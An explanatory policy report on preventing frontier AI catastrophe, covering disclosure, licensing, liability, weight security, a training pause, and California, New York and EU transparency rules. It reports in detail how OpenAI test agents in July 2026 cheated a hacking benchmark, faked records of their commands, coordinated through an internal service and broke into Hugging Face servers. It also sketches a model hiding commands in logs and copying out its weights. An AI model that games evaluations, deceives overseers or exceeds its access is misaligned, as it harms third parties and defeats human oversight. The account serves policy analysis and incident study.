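# Policy options for preventing AI catastrophe: transparency, evaluation and a pause on frontier training

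## What are these policies meant to prevent, and at what points can they act?

Frontier AI policy covers the laws, company commitments and proposed treaties that deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2025 the policy options ranged from requiring these companies to publish their safety plans, through compulsory testing, to halting the training of more capable models. Supporters of these options disagree about much, but they all want to prevent a catastrophe that an advanced model causes or makes possible.

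Some legal texts set a numerical threshold for catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

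Campaigners for a halt usually want to prevent a far larger catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes the death of everyone among the possible outcomes. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants an international agreement to stop frontier AI development.

### The routes to catastrophe

One of the four routes to catastrophe that Barnett and Scher describe is misuse, in which somebody uses a model to make a weapon they could not otherwise make, or to break into computer systems that many people depend on. Biology is a particular worry because defence may be slower than attack. In 2026, Fist and Khan, two analysts at the Institute for Progress, a US policy institute, doubted that anyone could produce enough protective equipment in time to stop an engineered virus. They also pointed to research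 in which AI models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists on questions about difficult laboratory protocols. Neither result shows that an untrained person with a chatbot could make and release an engineered virus, which is the step that matters most for misuse.

Loss of control means that a model, or many copies of it, acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and those people cannot stop it. Barnett and Scher call this the default outcome if companies soon build AI that far surpasses people in every strategically important activity, but nobody has built such AI yet and the forecast is contested.

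AI competition could also lead to war. If one state looked likely to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, its rivals might sabotage its projects, and the sabotage could escalate. The final route to catastrophe is a lasting concentration of power, such as a stable global dictatorship. Fist and Khan describe a corporate version, in which one company keeps its best model to itself and gains a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion.

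SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers misuse and loss of control, but not war between states or who ends up with power. A measure that reduces one of these risks can increase another. For example, Barnett and Scher judge that a single US government project would reduce misuse, because fewer people could get hold of the models, but they rate its risks of war and lock-in as high.

### How a company makes a frontier model

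The earliest point at which policies can act is the supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes computing power, or "compute", from many thousands of specialised processors working together in data centres. Chips and data centres are the most physical part of the business, so they are the easiest for a government to see. Officials can track chip sales, block exports or require owners to register large data centres. Barnett and Scher rely heavily on chip controls in their plans for a halt, but they warn that training may become harder to see if it comes to need less hardware.

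Pretraining is the next stage and usually the largest. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to reduce its errors. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so theft of weights is a separate policy problem.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. Take an invented model with 1 trillion weights, which its developer trains on 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. That gives

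6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 9,500 years on a single chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about ten weeks on fifty thousand such chips. SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so this model would be just above the threshold.

A government could require notice of such a run before it starts, or forbid it. The FLOP total is at best a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do, but a company can estimate it in advance.

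Pretraining produces a model that is good at predicting text. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL) to make it good at completing tasks. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, even if that behavior is cheating. An overseer can read the model's written reasoning and its actions during the run, and a rule could require the company to do this and to stop the run if it finds something alarming.

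After that, and often before training is complete, the company's own staff start using the model, a stage called internal deployment. Fist and Khan put the usual gap between internal deployment and public release at weeks to months. Outsiders see almost nothing of this period unless the company has to report on it or lets an assessor in. A rule could require safety tests before internal use begins, or limit what the model may access inside the company.

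Release is the most visible stage and the obvious place to require a test or a licence. The kind of release matters because a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut users off, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

### AI that builds AI

These stages used to run in one direction, from chips to customers. They now form a loop, because companies use each model to help make the next one. This is called recursive self-improvement, a term that covers very different levels of automation. At the lowest level, an engineer asks a model to fix a bug. At higher levels, a model runs a whole experiment that a person chose, or decides which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste. At the highest level, a model builds a more capable successor without human help, and the successor does the same.

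Fist and Khan find clear evidence of fast progress in coding and weaker evidence of it in research taste. They also acknowledge that a shortage of compute, or diminishing returns to research, could keep AI improving at about its present speed even as models take over more of the work. Amodei (2026) is much more definite. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also has a product to sell. How much AI has sped up AI research is a question of measurement, and the answer is disputed.

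Even the milder versions make internal use matter as much as release. A model that writes its successor's training code affects that successor even if no customer ever uses the model. Fist and Khan worry that dangerous abilities would arrive before anyone had prepared for them, while people checked less and less of the work. If the model doing the work had harmful tendencies, it could pass them on. The gap between the company's models and the public's would also widen. If progress ran at five times today's speed, a company that kept its best model in-house for two months would be as far ahead of the public as ten months would put it today.

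### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case so far of a model causing trouble before release came in July 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a command line, and a company can run thousands of agents from one model at once. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

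Two reports followed on August 26, one from OpenAI and the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact their text.

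OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with one known vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages.

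The agents should have had no internet access and no contact with each other. But they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folder names. It asked for help in a folder name. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by July 13 about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

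The agents found a way to cheat almost at once by computing the correct flag for any task. They kept going because they wrongly assumed, based on the published ExploitGym paper, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version ran no such check. They built easier copies of the target software and set traps to learn how the scorer ran. They also found a way to show one command in their records while running another. About 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes, and all the ones the investigators spotted were small tests.

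The attack grew out of this search for information about the scorer. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The next day it uploaded a rigged dataset that exposed private files on a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on the company's machines. About 700 agents joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were after answers to the test, which was partly right. Wijk and colleagues used an AI tool to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or earlier attempts in 89.

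Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. A few refused to take part. Most carried on.

The intrusion was a serious security breach, but its consequences were slight. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the test. He also wrote that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Separately, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which triggered an alarm on July 19 that led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

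There had been earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' traffic took Artifactory down. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted the tests on July 7.

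The agents' conduct fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage was far smaller than the definition requires. The timing may matter more to a legislator, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A law that required approval only at release would not have covered them. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose usual safeguards were switched off for the test. OpenAI says that its normal product settings can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have paged its security team over a day before the breach. Both findings come from checks OpenAI ran on itself after the event. If they hold up, a rule extending existing safeguards to internal testing would have helped a lot here. OpenAI has since moved in that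 direction, after pausing some of its training.

People disagree about how much can be inferred from the incident about a larger loss of control. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that the incident feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that she thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company within six months. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could seize much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A reader of Cotra's essay offered a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish a task, and that hiding things and talking to others helped it do so.

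The transcripts mostly support the reader's view of the agents' motives. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to tamper with their records, they were trying to mislead the scorer, never a human investigator. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something, which is hard to reconcile with each agent simply pursuing its own score. And a faked record misleads a person just as well as it misleads a program. Cotra's path to a takeover also requires several things that did not happen in July, such as agents recruiting later models and permanently disabling the company's monitoring.

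The investigators could not settle it either. Their remit did not include whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

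## Which options were proposed in 2025, and how did experts rate them?

US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150. The press called them all "AI legislation". In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) say they think this label blurs the difference between a bill on deepfakes and one on rogue AI. They sort bills by the harm they address, the design of the intervention and whom they target. The smaller set of measures against catastrophe discussed in 2025 can be sorted in much the same way. The table lists these measures roughly from mildest to strongest.

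| Option | What it acts on | Who must act | Main route to catastrophe it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What companies reveal about risks and incidents | Legislatures, companies | Misuse and loss of control, indirectly |
| Testing | A model's dangerous abilities and behaviour | Companies, government test centres | Misuse, loss of control |
| Audits | A company's safety practices and claims | Outside assessors, with the company's cooperation | Misuse, loss of control |
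| Licensing | Permission to train or release a model | Legislatures, a regulator | Misuse, loss of control |
| Liability | What a company pays if it causes harm | Courts, legislatures | Misuse and loss of control, if the company can pay |
| Security of weights | Theft of the model | Companies, security agencies | Misuse |
| Chip export controls | Other countries' supply of computing power | Governments of chip-making countries | Misuse abroad, a rival's military lead |
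| Preparation for harm | How well society withstands an attack | Governments, DNA suppliers, software maintainers | Misuse |
| Single government-led project | Who may build frontier models | A national government | Misuse, a rival's military lead |
| Pause | Training of more capable models, for a limited time | Companies together, or governments by agreement | Loss of control |
| Prohibition | AI above a set level, with no end date | All the major AI powers | Loss of control, misuse |

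Preparation for harm fits this order badly, because it costs public money but restricts almost nobody. In the last column, most of the measures deal with misuse or loss of control, and none is mainly meant to prevent a lasting concentration of power. A government-led project might make such a concentration more likely.

### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a company would need a regulator's permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Regulators already approve new medicines and nuclear power stations this way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes requirements that rise with a model's capabilities. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to prove that their systems were suitable for release, and independent auditors, either governmental or government-accredited, could prohibit the release.

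Whether a company has to prove its model is safe matters more than what it has to disclose. If its tests are inconclusive, a disclosure law lets it publish them and carry on, whereas a licensing law makes it wait. But a licensing regulator would need to know what counts as proof. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that the danger thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks were often vague. Only xAI had named the tests it would use, and it had not said what scores would trigger a response. Without clear thresholds, a strict regulator might refuse every application, in effect imposing a pause that nobody had voted for, while a lenient one would end up approving whatever the companies' tests supported.

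Licensing is also hard to time. A licence for release would miss models that stay inside the company, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A licence for training would come early enough, but the regulator would have to judge a model that did not exist yet, mostly from its planned size. Licensing could also favour large companies, which can afford the process more easily than small ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns in its 2026 report on automated AI research against creating a regulatory apparatus that concentrates power in a few companies.

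The closest the United States has come to licensing is a notification rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety results, but it did not require particular tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main state laws on frontier AI, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require companies to publish safety frameworks but not to get permission. Yet according to IFP, by August 2026 the government had restricted the deployment of at least one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities. It did so without a licensing system from which other companies could learn what to expect.

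### Liability

Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a victim sues the company that built or used the model and a court decides who pays. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, the victim must show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. This is hard with AI because a customer or a criminal usually stands between the developer and the victim, and the company holds most of the evidence. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim must still prove what caused the harm.

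The attraction is that no official has to work out the best precautions in advance. A company knows its own model better than a regulator does, and if it expects to pay for the damage, it has a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing it. The trouble comes when the damage is larger than the company. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected damage is

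0.001 × $2 trillion = $2 billion.

But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

If the company cared only about money, it would spend up to $100 million to remove the risk, even though spending up to twenty times as much would be worthwhile for everyone else. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, although insurers can run out of money too. The calculation doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

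The main reason to want liability alongside regulation is that rules can demand precautions against disasters no company could pay for, while lawsuits can deal with smaller harms that the rules' writers did not foresee. The combination also makes lawsuits easier, because a published safety plan is evidence of what a company knew and promised. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a September 2025 panel discussion, lists six tools, including the courts and safe harbors, which shield people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Without such protection, a company may choose not to investigate a danger, because a written record of its findings would be evidence against it.

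Europe has made the clearest change to the law. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes producers strictly liable when defects harm individuals. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. In the United States, victims have relied mainly on ordinary state law.

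### Security of weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file that fits on a portable hard drive. A thief who copies the file can remove the model's safeguards with a small amount of further training.

Companies can encrypt the file, give fewer employees access to it and limit the speed of outgoing data. At 10 megabits a second, 2 terabytes take more than 18 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. A foreign intelligence service is harder to stop because it can bribe staff or tamper with equipment before the company buys it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic and expect that companies will build advanced AI before they can protect it from states, and that adversaries of the United States will steal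 it.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock call for the government to issue voluntary security standards for the whole frontier AI supply chain. The US evidently still had no agreed standard in August 2026, when IFP was urging the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's centre for AI testing, to agree on guidelines and try them out in a government facility.

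Better security would make several of the other options more useful, because a licence or a pause achieves little if somebody else is running a stolen copy of the model. But it doesn't address the risks from weights that a company chooses to publish, or from paying customers with bad intentions. AI systems could also steal weights themselves, as the agents' break-in at OpenAI's own research cluster suggests.

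### Preparing for harm

The other measures try to keep dangerous models from being built or from reaching the wrong people. Supporters of resilience assume that these measures will sometimes fail. According to IFP, Chinese models and models with published weights have typically trailed the frontier by about eight months. In August 2026, IFP used that gap to estimate that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare.

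The best-developed proposal concerns screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers can order DNA by sending its sequence to a supplier, but so can someone trying to build a virus. A supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, a specialist reviews the order and can refuse it. An attacker might evade screening by splitting the sequence among several suppliers, using AI to redesign it so that it does the same job without resembling any known threat, or finding a supplier that doesn't screen.

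IFP wants Congress to close that last gap by amending a biotechnology bill to make screening compulsory. It also wants the White House science office to produce the screening framework that an earlier executive order requested. Neither had happened when IFP wrote. The case for screening is strong partly because screening would be useful even against an attacker with no AI, so it does not depend on how much AI helps an amateur. IFP says this question is hotly debated and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025.

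Other biological measures on IFP's list include permanent stockpiles of respirators and $80 million a year for a system that sequences samples from travellers, wastewater and hospitals to spot new pathogens. For computer security, IFP proposes a three-year national effort that uses frontier models to find and repair flaws in open-source software before attackers exploit them. Better cyber defences would also give some protection against a model that has escaped control, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack used methods any human intruder could use.

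Barnett and Scher agree with IFP that biological attack has the advantage over defence. IFP adds that AI helps attackers more, because attackers mainly need knowledge while defenders need factories and equipment. Barnett and Scher see the attackers' advantage as a reason not to rely on defence, while IFP thinks better defences would let AI advance further before anyone had to slow it down. IFP's argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, where AI can also write the repairs, but much weaker for a fast-spreading engineered virus.

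### A single government-led project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. The government would take over frontier AI development or combine it into one project.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible legal route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept national defence contracts and lets it control the distribution of materials needed for those contracts. If the project took all the computing power suitable for frontier training, nobody else could train frontier models, although the companies would still exist and the government would not have formally banned anything. Lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from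 Congress or the courts.

One project would be easier to guard than several companies and would end the race between those companies, but it could speed up the race between countries. Barnett and Scher write that for the strategy to succeed, the United States would have to stay ahead, avoid war, keep control of the AI it built, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. They consider the strategy too dangerous to support.

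Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Drawing on interviews with experts, she recommends seven features. They include a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs, a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and a channel for staff to dissent formally. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US intelligence system that in its first year cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

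She also wants the project to be able to stop if it finds that it cannot control what it is building. The weakness of this rule is that a government that founded the project to beat China would have to accept that China might get ahead.

The project was still hypothetical in August 2026. At that time, IFP assumed that private companies would develop AI and recommended equipping the government better by giving CAISI a budget of at least $84 million a year and having its staff work inside the companies.

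### What did experts think would work?

In January and February 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy about 11 categories of measures. Their study for the research organisation RAND, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

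After three rounds, the panel rated most of the categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors, a category that seems to include licensing. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

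The experts grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories as the rounds went on. They may have been persuaded by each other's objections. But the study also coincided with a change of government, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order in the month it began, so some of the shift may reflect these events. The panel was also so small that each expert counts for about four percentage points, so a narrow gap between two categories would mean very little.

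Uuk and colleagues had found much more support in a survey from late 2024. They asked 76 experts about 27 measures against systemic risks from general-purpose AI, meaning large-scale harms to areas such as public safety, infrastructure and democracy. Incident reporting combined with sharing security information ranked near the top, along with risk assessments and outside audits before release. Agreement varied with the type of risk, from 70% to 86% for risk assessments and from 62% to 87% for audits.

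Audits did very well in one study and very badly in the other, probably mostly because the experts were asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure would reduce a risk and whether it was technically feasible. The RAND panel judged laws and policies as ways of changing developers' incentives, which brings in politics and enforcement. An expert could consistently believe that a good audit would catch a dangerous model and that Congress would never require one. The two groups of experts also differed. Uuk and colleagues included specialists in weapons, infrastructure and discrimination, and had the European Union's AI Act in mind, whereas RAND's experts were all based in the United States. Neither group was a random sample of AI experts.

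The two studies do agree that getting information about risks from the companies is worthwhile. RAND's political forecast has held up so far, though it is still early in the five to ten years it covers. The binding US rules on frontier AI that IFP described in August 2026 were state laws, and the federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was still a bill.

Experts can give the remedies low ratings and still think the danger is large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue, according to MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

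### Four scenarios and five criteria

A survey of separate measures doesn't cover how they would work together. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher compared four situations the world might end up in.

In the option closest to the present, which they call Light-Touch, private companies develop AI and governments mostly leave them alone. They don't expect this to last, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their armed forces. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superhuman AI and uses it to control development everywhere else. In Threat of Sabotage, rival states hold each other back by threatening to damage any project that gets too far ahead. Their preferred option is an Off Switch, the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, followed at some point by a Halt that could last for decades. They rate the risks as follows.

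| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they are too favourable to the Halt. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the low ratings appear to describe a Halt that has already succeeded. An attempt that failed halfway, with some countries training in secret and others threatening them, would look more like Threat of Sabotage. They acknowledge that a Halt is not a complete strategy, that it would delay the benefits of AI, and that somebody could abuse the Off Switch for authoritarian ends.

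IFP starts from a different place. It was responding to a letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP thought the risks plausible but poorly measured, so it looked for measures that the government would not regret if the risks turned out to be small. It set five criteria. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
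- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks never arrive;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

IFP found 23 measures that it thinks pass, including DNA screening and guidelines for protecting weights. Winter and Bullock argue similarly that governments should build expertise and flexible legal powers now, at public expense, and regulate later if the need becomes clear.

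The third criterion rules out an immediate halt almost by definition, since a halt would be very expensive if the risks were small. This makes the list easy to support but limits what it can achieve. If Barnett and Scher are right about the default outcome, 23 low-regret measures will not be enough. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the short version of the IFP report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides.

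The two camps want some of the same things in the near term. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that there is too little political support for a halt today, and mainly ask governments to build the ability to carry one out. IFP wants the government to fund ways of checking how data centres use their chips, which a halt would also need. The two camps disagree about what should happen while the evidence is unclear. Under IFP's version of pacing, AI research would continue until it crossed a threshold for severe risk, and companies would then have a reason to move staff and computing power into safety work or useful products. Under a halt, frontier development would stay stopped until researchers had good reason to think it was safe to resume.

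## What do transparency laws make AI companies disclose?

Disclosure was the mildest option available in 2025, and the first that American states made binding on frontier companies. Supporters argued that legislators did not know enough to do more. Detailed safety rules would have to specify the dangers, tests and safeguards, and a few companies held most of that knowledge. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described critical information about frontier AI as "siloed in private companies" and argued that the government could not respond properly without it.

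Anthropic made a similar argument. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company feared that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it backed disclosure first, hoping the evidence would later allow narrower and better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by the state's governor, called its own version of this approach "trust but verify".

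Politics also shaped SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. He signed SB 53 the following year, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a new laboratory with billions from investors but no products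 would not count as large, however capable its model was.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

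The company must also publish a report whenever it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. They may black out trade secrets or security details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years. CSET thought companies should also publish the specification that defines how a model ought to behave and tell the public who has access to the most powerful capabilities, but SB 53 doesn't require either.

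Some information goes only to the state. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

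The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Deception is the only item on the list that can apply before anyone has suffered serious harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request.

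SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to it, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

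The whistleblower protections apply to few people, because a "covered employee" must have a job that includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but it gives less protection to someone worried about a danger that involves no violation.

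Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

### How do New York and the European Union compare?

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment copies most of California's definitions (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

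The European rules come from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". The safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how the makers of such models can meet their duties under the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

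| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, and "in detail" | To the Commission's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
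| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | To the AI Office, by release |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Regular report on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | None |
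| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who handle these risks | Nothing in the Act | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

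New York's new office has more powers and resources than California's. Large developers must register with it, disclose their main owners and pay its running costs, and the office can add reporting requirements without new legislation. Registration is not a licence, since the office does not judge whether a model is safe.

Europeans may see less than Californians, because much of the material goes to the Commission in confidence. The Commission can check it, though. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or take it off the market. Its fines are also much larger. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

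0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

A company that size might treat a $1 million fine in California as a minor cost. But as of December 2026, the Commission has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

### Who must be told about an incident?

Suppose a large developer with offices in California and New York uses an unreleased model to manage its computers. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its security team finds that the model has been altering activity logs to hide commands from the team and has copied its weights to a server outside the company. Nobody has been hurt, and the behaviour did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The team concludes at once that the model has made a catastrophe materially more likely.

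The company must report to New York's office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. It has until Tuesday, March 16, to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the team had found an imminent danger to life, both states would have required the company to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, by the morning of Tuesday, March 2.

The EU's Code treats a model copying its own weights to the outside as a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for telling the AI Office, which would be Saturday, March 6. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. The company would be wise to report if it sells an earlier version of the same model in Europe, but it may have no duty to if the model is a separate research project.

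Neither state would have required a report if the team had decided on Monday morning that the model's behaviour did not materially increase catastrophic risk. A slow investigation helps the company less in New York, where the 72 hours can start once it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, than in California, where the period starts when it discovers the incident.

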